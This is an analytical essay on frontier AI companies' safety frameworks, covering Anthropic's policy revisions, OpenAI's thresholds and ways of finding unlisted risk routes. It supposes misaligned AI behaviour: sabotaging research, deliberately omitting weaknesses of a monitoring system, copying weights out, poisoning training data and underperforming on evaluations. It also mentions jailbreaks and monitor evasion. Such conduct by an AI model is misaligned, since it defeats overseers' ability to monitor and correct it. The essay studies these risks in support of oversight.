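2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
3. Show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety mechanisms.
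4. Forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round.

The first requirement directly addresses over-specified scenarios. In the payroll example, a developer that had tested only stolen sign-in details would have to explain why the fake request to HR didn't matter. Version 1.0 had no requirement as explicit, so the looser policy was more demanding in this respect.

If the argument failed, version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, even without proof that it had. The company applied this rule in May 2025, when it activated stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. A requirement without a preset score can evidently still bind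 a company, at least when the safeguards are affordable.

### Which insiders count?

Anthropic also had to decide which thieves its security should stop, much as the NRC had to decide what kind of attacker nuclear plants should defend against. Version 2.2 lists criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and some state programmes, among others, but excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The list is more exact than version 1.0, which referred mainly to "non-state attackers" and set a goal of making theft by states expensive.

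Version 2.2 then removed some employees from the threats Anthropic would guard against, keeping "basic" insiders but excluding "sophisticated" ones. A footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so it covers anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the model's weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

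Anthropic based this on its threat models. In its weapons scenario, many people used an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought they were more likely to get through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, the main concern was that AI systems themselves would sabotage the company's work, which does not require theft.

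It is right to choose which attackers to consider by the harm they could cause. But a single employee could give everyone an unguarded model by publishing the weights online, so the small number of possible thieves isn't enough to show that the risk is low. If 50 people could take the weights and each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 5%. Anthropic would need a reason to think each person's chance was much lower than 0.1%, and the changelog contains no such reason.

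The timing also raises the suspicion that Anthropic wanted an easier standard, because it narrowed the list of thieves in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. But it may have just thought harder about the standard because it was about to use it. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, just as GAO couldn't tell why the NRC had removed weapons from its definition of the attacker.

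### What version 3.0 stopped specifying

By February 2026, Anthropic had decided that listing the safeguards for future models in advance was "overly rigid". It preferred to specify what argument a developer should make and which actors it should cover. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

For example, under the thresholds for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal its model. This specifies the actors and how they get access to the model but not what they do next, so the argument still covers them if they change weapon or method.

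But these arguments are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of them but says it cannot commit to all of them alone. It firmly promises more modest measures, such as keeping its existing weapons safeguards and publishing a risk report every three to six months.

The requirement about missing threat models also became weaker. Under version 3.4, a risk report has to describe Anthropic's threat models and explain how it chose them, but it doesn't have to rule out substantial risk from untested threat models. A very strong argument about small teams would have to cover untested routes anyway, but that argument is part of the industry recommendations.

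Version 3.0 also covers fewer harms. Williams and Freund note that it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all references to cyber operations, which the previous version had listed for continuing assessment. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy, but the two researchers suggest that it may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Within about two months, Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, that was strong at hacking, but the company's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic limited access anyway, so a company may still act on a danger that its framework leaves out, but outsiders then have no published commitment to hold it to.

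### A more exact threshold for AI research

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on automated AI research. Version 3.0 set the threshold at two years of AI progress compressed into one, and some readers wondered whether this meant twice as much progress in AI capabilities or twice as much work from each researcher. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified progress in capabilities. The distinction matters because researchers could do twice as much work without making twice as much progress.

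Version 3.4 gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two normal years into one, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the yearly figure instead would give 18 and set the threshold far too low.

A model can now cross the threshold in either of two ways:

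- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

The second condition requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

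The second condition deliberately excludes cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since ninefold progress would otherwise have taken two years. But overall progress would be no faster than before, so the condition would not apply. Anthropic excludes such cases because the trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating.

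That is reasonable if the worry is runaway improvement in AI. But the threshold's general description also covers AI that dramatically speeds up fields such as weapons development. Tools that could double the pace of AI research might also help in those fields, even if overall AI progress did not speed up. By making the definition more exact, Anthropic tied it more closely to one route to harm.

The new wording clarifies what Anthropic means by doubled progress, but it still doesn't specify which tests or measurements would convince the company that progress had doubled. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

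### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund, and gives the fullest argument for it. He thinks a rigid commitment helps only if the people who write it predict the future well. If they predict badly, staff may have to spend time on a safeguard that does little good. People who find a rule unreasonable also tend to follow its wording but neglect its purpose. This is Goodhart's law applied to a policy instead of a test.

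Karnofsky's second argument concerns honesty about what models can do. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause development while its competitors carried on, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think this pressure led to any unreasonable decisions by the company, but he wanted to remove it.

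Karnofsky thinks specific goals can help. He credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to jailbreak for weapons purposes. That goal was ambitious but achievable, and it required many teams to cooperate, which a public commitment gave them a reason to do. He thinks the results for security were mixed, since the focus on protecting weights may have drawn effort away from many small, ordinary improvements. The safeguards for the higher thresholds looked impossible to achieve in time without something like a pause, so they gave staff little useful direction.

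Version 3.0 therefore adds a public roadmap of near-term safety goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them, including one to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Meeting that goal is weak evidence of whether the projects will work, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals.

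Karnofsky works for Anthropic, and the change freed the company from a potentially very expensive promise, so his argument deserves some scepticism. His account of the pressure is more credible because it embarrasses his employer. But it doesn't show that exact thresholds were the problem, because the pressure came from the consequences of crossing one. A vague threshold with the same consequences would put staff under the same pressure and make it easier for them to give in.

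Unwelcome findings should be easier to report when they have less serious consequences for the company, and this is the best argument for the new risk reports. The drawback is that an honest report of high risk no longer obliges Anthropic to stop.

### The case against flexibility

Critics worry that a company with flexible rules will interpret them to justify what it already wants to do. When Anthropic released version 2.0, some complained that the company had replaced numbers that outsiders could check with a promise to justify its decisions later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of company policies by the research group SaferAI, found the same problem across the industry. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause, and often don't say who makes the final decision.

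On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's framework dropped this lower threshold and kept only the higher one. It also dropped the commitment to make an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned AI once a model crossed the lower threshold.

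The result for Opus 4.6 probably did not cause the change, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 requires similar analysis for future models. Still, Anthropic dropped a commitment just as it was finding it difficult to show that the commitment didn't yet apply. Anyone who had relied on it has good reason to be less confident in the company's next commitment.

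Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy already had an escape clause. In version 1.0, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. Version 2.0 broadened it to cover a competitor that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old commitment was much less firm than many people believed, and Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

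They compare three things Anthropic could have done when it couldn't provide the required safeguards. It could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk. They prefer the third option, dropping the commitment openly and adding other measures. They particularly welcome the risk reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

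The two researchers still worry most that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report also leaves out important information. Version 3.2 improved this slightly by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, to request a review. The researchers also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

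Williams and Freund are right that an honest limited commitment is better than one nobody expects the company to keep. But competition explains only some of the commitments Anthropic gave up. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, while arguing that its list of threat models is complete takes at most a few weeks of expert time. Anthropic could have dropped the pause and kept that requirement as a firm promise.

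### OpenAI's broader thresholds

OpenAI also simplified its framework. Before April 2025, it had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the revised rules, it could release a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released something similar.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical weapons, and keeps two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the changes that a model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one with Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways".

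These general definitions don't depend on a particular actor, method or test, so an attacker can't fall outside them by making a small change of plan. They also make Critical capability very hard to rule out, because evaluators can test whether a model helps with known routes but can't list new ones in advance.

OpenAI faced this difficulty in August 2026. Internal evaluations of Astra, an unreleased model, showed large advances in hacking and in coding with little supervision. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, based on test results and expert judgment. As with Anthropic's biology decision, a threshold without a simple pass mark led to a public warning, which is evidence that flexible thresholds can constrain companies.

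The framework covers a narrower range of dangers. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only "specific named and measurable things". To qualify, a threat must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either instant or impossible to undo. The measurability requirement creates a streetlight bias, because it excludes dangers that nobody knows how to test, however serious they are.

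OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping a second list of risks for which it is still developing threat models and tests, such as models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A separate list makes sense because a company can hardly apply a threshold it can't measure, but it helps only if OpenAI moves risks to its first list in time.

Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI moved it out of the framework and now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The political limits would not apply to the payroll outsider, whose fake request to HR has nothing to do with politics. The other measures might still stop the outsider, but OpenAI would have no persuasion threshold to test its models against before release.

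Critics also complain that the document contains little about testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework hardly discusses the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the reports that accompany each model. OpenAI can therefore update its tests easily, but readers can't tell from the framework alone whether a test covers one route or twenty.

Meta, by contrast, includes concrete scenarios in its framework, such as a small cell of people with limited skill carrying out complex laboratory work. An outsider can read such a scenario and suggest a route to harm that it omits. This is harder with OpenAI's definitions, which are general enough to cover nearly every route and don't describe any specific one.

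### How the published frameworks scored

In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers compared 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score doesn't reflect the changes in version 3.0 of its framework, which came later.

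Companies did no better on identifying risks, the part of the rating that includes risk models.

| Part of the rating | Median score | Score for combining the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk models | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company with the best existing commitment on every criterion. Even that company would get less than half the marks for identifying risks, so copying competitors would not be enough. Governance has the most room for quick improvement, perhaps because companies can borrow methods from other industries.

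The researchers mostly scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgment. A company with one excellent risk model and little else in writing would score badly. Companies also score higher for specifying things in advance, such as how much risk they will accept. Every company scored below 25% on that item. Because the rating treats advance commitments as good, it can't be used to determine whether Karnofsky is right that they often do harm.

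The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so outsiders can distinguish a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic already keeps such a log, but its entry for version 3.0 only refers readers to a separate announcement, which does not explain why cyber operations disappeared.

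Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified. Their frameworks focus on fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking, and few describe any process for finding others. More flexible tests won't fix this, because a company can change its tests every month and still test for the same dangers.

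## Did Anthropic's 2026 change to its novel-weapons threshold narrow it too far?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. CB-2 covers new weapons and more capable attackers. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy. Before that, a model crossed the threshold if it gave these attackers significant help towards a new weapon. Now it has to replace a kind of expertise that only a few hundred people have.

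The new wording is easier to test and fixes some problems with the old one. But it no longer covers a model that greatly helps a team of experts without replacing any of them, and that gap is large enough to need its own threshold.

### What changed, clause by clause

The old wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and the new wording is still in force in *Version 3.4* (2026).

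| Clause | Old wording | New wording | Is the threshold now easier or harder to cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Harder |
| Actor | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Depends on the team |
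| Steps | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design and deploy it from end to end | Harder |
| Comparison | None stated | What the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier, if gains come in small steps |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |

A team with millions of dollars needs less help from the model than a moderately resourced one. But the new wording assumes that the team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. If a state programme already employs one, the model would not be replacing anyone, even if it saved years of work. Anthropic designed its March 2025 version of the threshold for almost exactly this case, since it covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes.

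The policy's end-to-end condition, which lists design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination "as relevant", is ambiguous. It could require the model to supply specialist knowledge at every stage, or only require that the team be able to finish the whole job with the model's help. The second reading fits the text better, because the team does the work. Even on that reading, the condition seems to exclude a team that uses the model for design and gets the rest from someone else, a division of labor also seen in the criminal trade in stolen login details. The new threshold also drops the word "obtain", so help with stealing or buying a weapon no longer counts.

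The 2023 baseline is a clear improvement. If evaluators compare each model only with the one before, they may find a small increase every time and never a significant one. Ten successive 20% increases would multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.2¹⁰, or about six. With a fixed baseline, evaluators have to count all ten. A developer also can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's 2026 model gives the same help.

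Lowering the level of harm needed to meet the threshold was sensible too. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Under the old wording, a model could have made such an event much more likely without crossing the threshold.

### Is the new threshold strictly harder to cross?

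A model could cross the new threshold without crossing the old one, because the main clauses of the two thresholds specify different levels of harm. One critic online was therefore wrong to call the new threshold strictly harder to cross.

| | Weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Weapon far more harmful than COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives significant help but can't replace a specialist | Crosses neither | Crosses only the old threshold |
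| Model can replace a specialist | Crosses only the new threshold | Crosses both |

The critic is still probably right that the new threshold is harder to cross in practice. Models tend to become useful assistants to experts before they can replace those experts, so a model will probably cross the old threshold first. A model that crosses only the new one is harder to imagine. If it could replace a world-leading specialist on a weapon as harmful as COVID-19, it would presumably also give significant help with something worse.

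### Clarification or revision?

Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which it released two days after the new version of its policy took effect. It believes its earlier arguments that a model did not cross the old threshold also apply to the new one. In the policy's changelog, however, Anthropic calls the change a revision, made to "better track the threat model of concern". It is a revision, because some possible models would cross one threshold but not the other.

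Anthropic's claim about its earlier arguments is plausible, because the company had found that Mythos Preview was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses, all of which a world-leading specialist would be good at. But a second critic pointed out that a model that doesn't cross the new threshold may still have crossed the old one.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that the new wording did not change the result for Opus 4.8. It had found Mythos Preview to be below the threshold under the old wording, and it judged Opus 4.8 to be no more capable in this area. If both judgments were right, Opus 4.8 was below the old threshold as well.

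However, Anthropic was unsure how much either model could speed up weapons development by attackers who already had expertise. It was least certain about the kind of attacker that the old wording gave as its example, "expert-backed teams." Under the new wording, that uncertainty affects the verdict much less.

### Is scarce expertise the only bottleneck?

The new threshold treats scarce expertise as the "primary barrier" to new weapons. If every route depends on a world-leading specialist, this is a good bottleneck to watch. thezvi calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at it. One online critic argued that many smaller barriers together protect the public, and that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of good virologists instead of one of the world's best.

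Anthropic's own description of the problem gives the critics some support. In the system card, Anthropic says that the processes it tests often have many bottlenecks and that developing new weapons adds more. It also says that practical laboratory knowledge and access to materials are difficult to quantify.

If a team must complete five independent steps and has a 30% chance of success at each, its overall chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 45%, the overall chance becomes about 1.85%, more than seven times as high. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could make an attack much more likely to succeed without replacing a specialist at any step.

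The estimates in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report have the same structure. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Thezvi reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times higher and would fit about ten such actors.

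thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low and points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. If a model doubled that chance, it would double the overall risk. Under the new threshold, this would count only if the model had done it by standing in for a specialist.

Thresholds can cover more than one bottleneck. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, proposes a capability threshold for each of three technical barriers that now make a virus attack by one person or a very small group very unlikely. But it describes this scenario as only one narrow route and says that state programmes need a separate analysis, so its thresholds could not simply replace Anthropic's.

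### What the two design tests can rule out

Anthropic ran two automated tests for CB-2 on Opus 4.8, both with the company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives measurements of how well some RNA sequences perform an undisclosed function, then predicts the results for other sequences and designs better ones. Since 2018, Dyno has given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. In the other test, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. The sequences in both tests are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

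Anthropic calls each test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". As with the older biology benchmarks, a low score is therefore reassuring, but a high one doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

Opus 4.8 scored below the 75th percentile of the human participants on design but above the 90th on prediction. According to Anthropic, a later model, Opus 5, matched top performers in the US job market. The RNA test can no longer do much to rule out danger from a model that performs this well.

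The tests also cover only part of what the threshold describes, leaving out formulation, dissemination and chemical weapons. Anthropic chose to test sequence design because many biological routes depend on it, which is a good reason.

Anthropic also changed how it interpreted the RNA test after seeing the results for Opus 4.8. The model had beaten Mythos Preview at ranking all the sequences, by 0.786 to 0.768 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Anthropic then added a measure for only the top-ranked sequences, and on this measure Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. The new measure makes sense, because people would normally develop only the most promising sequences. Still, Anthropic introduced it to explain a score that went against its conclusion, so the measure would be more convincing if it produced the same result on a new set of sequences.

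For Opus 5, Anthropic again skipped tests with human experts and relied on a comparison with an earlier model, this time Mythos 5. The argument was weaker than it had been for Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger. For example, when both models could learn from earlier attempts at the RNA test, Mythos 5 did slightly better on all but one measure. That is a small difference to rely on when deciding whether to consult experts, given that the weapons in question could kill millions.

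### What the experts said about Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did consult experts about Claude Mythos 5.1, a later and somewhat stronger model. The experts worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4.

| Rating | What the model's help was worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | Comparable to a junior specialist |
| 2 | Saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields |
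| 3 | Comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert |

The biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it 0. The experts also thought the scenarios were largely feasible. But according to Anthropic, no expert has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading expert.

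Anthropic also paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using AI models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts graded the plans. The trial was meant to test whether generalists with a model could match world-leading specialists, which is close to the new threshold's criterion. A test for "significantly help" would be much harder to design, because nobody has said how much help is significant.

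Anthropic concluded from its tests that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. It found the model weak at coming up with new ideas, poor at strategic judgment, and prone to mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

Independent reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but they criticised how much the decision depended on a few people. There may have been fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. If one in ten experts would give a model the top rating, a random panel of nine would have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of including no such expert.

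The reviewers also suspected that Mythos 5.1 could have done better on the RNA test with a larger budget. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model.

The reviewers' most serious complaint was about independence. Anthropic had let outsiders test a version of the model for other risks, such as autonomy, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risks. The reviewers wanted, at a minimum, an assessor who could see the non-public evidence and ask follow-up questions. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of how this could work. Such an assessor could also ask whether the model would have crossed the old threshold, which Anthropic no longer says in its system cards.

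### Has a model already crossed the old threshold?

Press coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report suggests that the change to the novel-weapons threshold might have narrowed it too far. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the change and reports that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The trading platform Webull carried a similar account, in which Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly assist such actors.

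Neither account proves that a model crossed the old CB-2 threshold. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic uses "significant uplift" in reference to people with basic technical backgrounds and known weapons, which the CB-1 threshold covers. The "relevant" actors in the Risk Report could well be the same people.

The expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 are better evidence. A model that saves experts meaningful time, or is as useful as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, could reasonably count as a significant help to an expert-backed team. If so, Mythos 5.1 met the first clause of the old threshold. To meet the rest, it would have to be able to give the same help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, and the ratings don't show whether it could.

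### What difference does the threshold make?

The gap matters less if Anthropic adds safeguards anyway. It already applies its CB-1 protections to its recent models, so an expert team would also have to get past filters designed to block requests for help with weapons. For Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also restricted access to some advanced biology research, even though it decided that neither model crossed CB-2.

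This fits thezvi's expectation that Anthropic will treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, whatever the wording. thezvi also expects the company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The public would then be relying more on Anthropic's judgment than on the threshold.

If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share this work with policymakers. Governments would benefit from having that work before a model can replace a world-leading specialist, because they may need years to act on it.

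*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces bottlenecks. One of these could cover significant help to a team that already has experts. For that level, Anthropic could keep the 2023 baseline and the lower level of harm, and give "significant" a testable definition, such as halving the time an expert team needs for a harmless but comparable project. The warning could require Anthropic to start its work with policymakers and have outside experts examine the evidence, without necessarily delaying a release.

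## How can evaluators find routes that nobody listed?

A threshold covers only the routes its authors could imagine, so evaluators also need ways to look for others. They can ask more people, work backward from the harm, let testers try whatever they like, or study what has already gone wrong. These methods all find routes a single team would miss, but none can prove the list is complete.

### Asking people who have not seen the list

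The simplest method is to ask outside experts, preferably before they see the developer's list, because people who read a list first tend to add variations on it. In the example of the payroll outsider, a fraud investigator would probably name the fake request to HR at once, while a software tester might start with flaws in the payroll program and never consider the fake request.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) and found a gap in its argument about automated AI research. The argument relied largely on Anthropic's models being far from able to fully automate the research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. METR added that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

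Evaluators can easily get another list from an AI model, but models miss routes too. According to thezvi, Anthropic knew of some simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal AI use. When it asked Mythos 5 and other models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, the models didn't mention them. A misaligned model could also deliberately omit a weakness.

### Estimating how many routes are missing

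The overlap between two independent lists can also give a rough idea of how many routes both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one team lists 20 routes, another lists 15, and 10 routes are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 routes, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the routes that exist, the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams listed 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 routes, so about 5 are on neither list.

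Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. With 8 shared routes, the estimate would be 37.5 routes in total, with 10 or 11 missing, while with 12 it would be 25, with only 2 missing. Someone also has to judge whether two differently worded routes are the same, and those judgments could easily change the overlap by that much.

Shared blind spots are a worse problem. The calculation assumes that a route on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, but both teams will tend to think of the obvious routes. Suppose there are 110 routes, of which 10 are so obvious that every team lists them. The first team adds 10 of the 100 obscure routes at random, and the second adds 5. On average, the teams will have 10 × 5 / 100 = 0.5 obscure routes in common, so their lists will usually share 10 or 11 routes. The estimate will again be about 30, although the teams have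 missed about 85 routes.

Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep looking when the overlap is small, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few routes are missing, because the teams may think alike. Choosing teams with different backgrounds helps with this, but if the teams deliberately divide up the subject, they will share too few routes and the estimate will be too high. The method also does not measure how dangerous the missing routes are.

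### Working backward from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, starts with the harm instead of the attacker. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them. For payroll, the loss is an employee's wages, and the hazard is that the company pays an account the employee did not choose.
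2. Draw the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what feedback they get. An employee asks HR for a change, HR enters it in the payroll software, and the software tells the bank whom to pay. Payslips and confirmation messages provide feedback.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each instruction, ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
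4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

HR's instruction to change an employee's bank details is dangerous if the employee never asked for the change. HR might still issue it because of a forged email, because someone has signed in as the employee, or because an outsider has bribed a member of staff. The analyst has found the fake request to HR, which was missing from the payroll attack tree, by asking about HR's decisions rather than listing known attacks. Asking about missing instructions reveals another possible weakness, that nobody tells the bank to recall a suspicious payment.

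STPA can still miss anything the analyst leaves out of the diagram, so it suits a single company or test set-up much better than a general AI model. It also tends to produce a long list of scenarios with no estimate of how likely each one is.

### Letting testers choose the route

In open-ended red-teaming, testers get a goal and access to the system but no prescribed method. They may find a route that depends on model behavior that an expert writing a list would be unlikely to predict. When they succeed, they have also shown that the route works.

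thezvi reports that a METR staff member tried to get around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This is mildly reassuring about severity, but if one person can find several, there are probably more.

Red teams run out of time, and they search in the areas they know best. They also tend to take the test set-up for granted. For example, someone hired to attack a model may never ask whether the test computer is connected to the real internet.

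### Learning from real misuse

Reports of real misuse can supply routes that nobody on a planning team would have suggested. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse and helps improve the company's defences. Evaluators can turn a reported case into a scenario, then change the target, the tools and the order of steps to see whether the model still helps.

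However, these reports cover only attackers who got caught, and waiting for a first case is unacceptable for the worst harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports searching for unknown risks in advance because some harms could be irreversible and leave little chance to learn from experience.

Public incident databases are also limited by what companies disclose and journalists report. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in one such database, draws on an article about a report that Anthropic published. If Anthropic had not published that report, the database would probably have had nothing to record.

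### A published list and what it left out

Anthropic's February Risk Report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as copying its weights to an outside server or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic was fairly open about the list's limits. It called the eight "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high confidence about the whole.

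In a section headed "Other pathways", Anthropic then concedes that many other routes exist and that the range of such risks is not well understood. It claims only that the listed routes, together with unlisted ones that the same safeguards would stop, cover the vast majority of the risk. The argument relies on bottlenecks, because most of the eight pathways require a model either to misbehave often or to do something complicated without getting caught. It might not cover an unlisted route that required neither.

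thezvi objects that ruling out eight known routes says little about the next one if Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. To count for much, the list would have to work like a held-out test set, which is a set of examples that developers keep aside while building a system. Anthropic could get closer to this by fixing its safeguards first, then asking outsiders for new routes and checking how many the safeguards would stop.

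The relevant routes also depend on who can use a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its assessment covered two more routes: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Both were already on the February list, but Anthropic had not discussed them in its risk update for the restricted Mythos Preview. Evaluators should recheck the whole list whenever access to a model changes, even if its abilities stay the same.

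The February report also names circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is a deployment where a listed pathway clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing. Such warnings are useful because they can prompt evaluators to look again before anyone has identified the new route.

In February, Anthropic overlooked a route that didn't involve misaligned models. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that employed them could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker. Anthropic later admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

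A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and concluded that similar unknown problems were now more likely. That is the right response, because finding one missing route is evidence about how good the search was. In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained unauthorised access to models, and this was discovered only through an outside tip.

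### When the test itself caused harm

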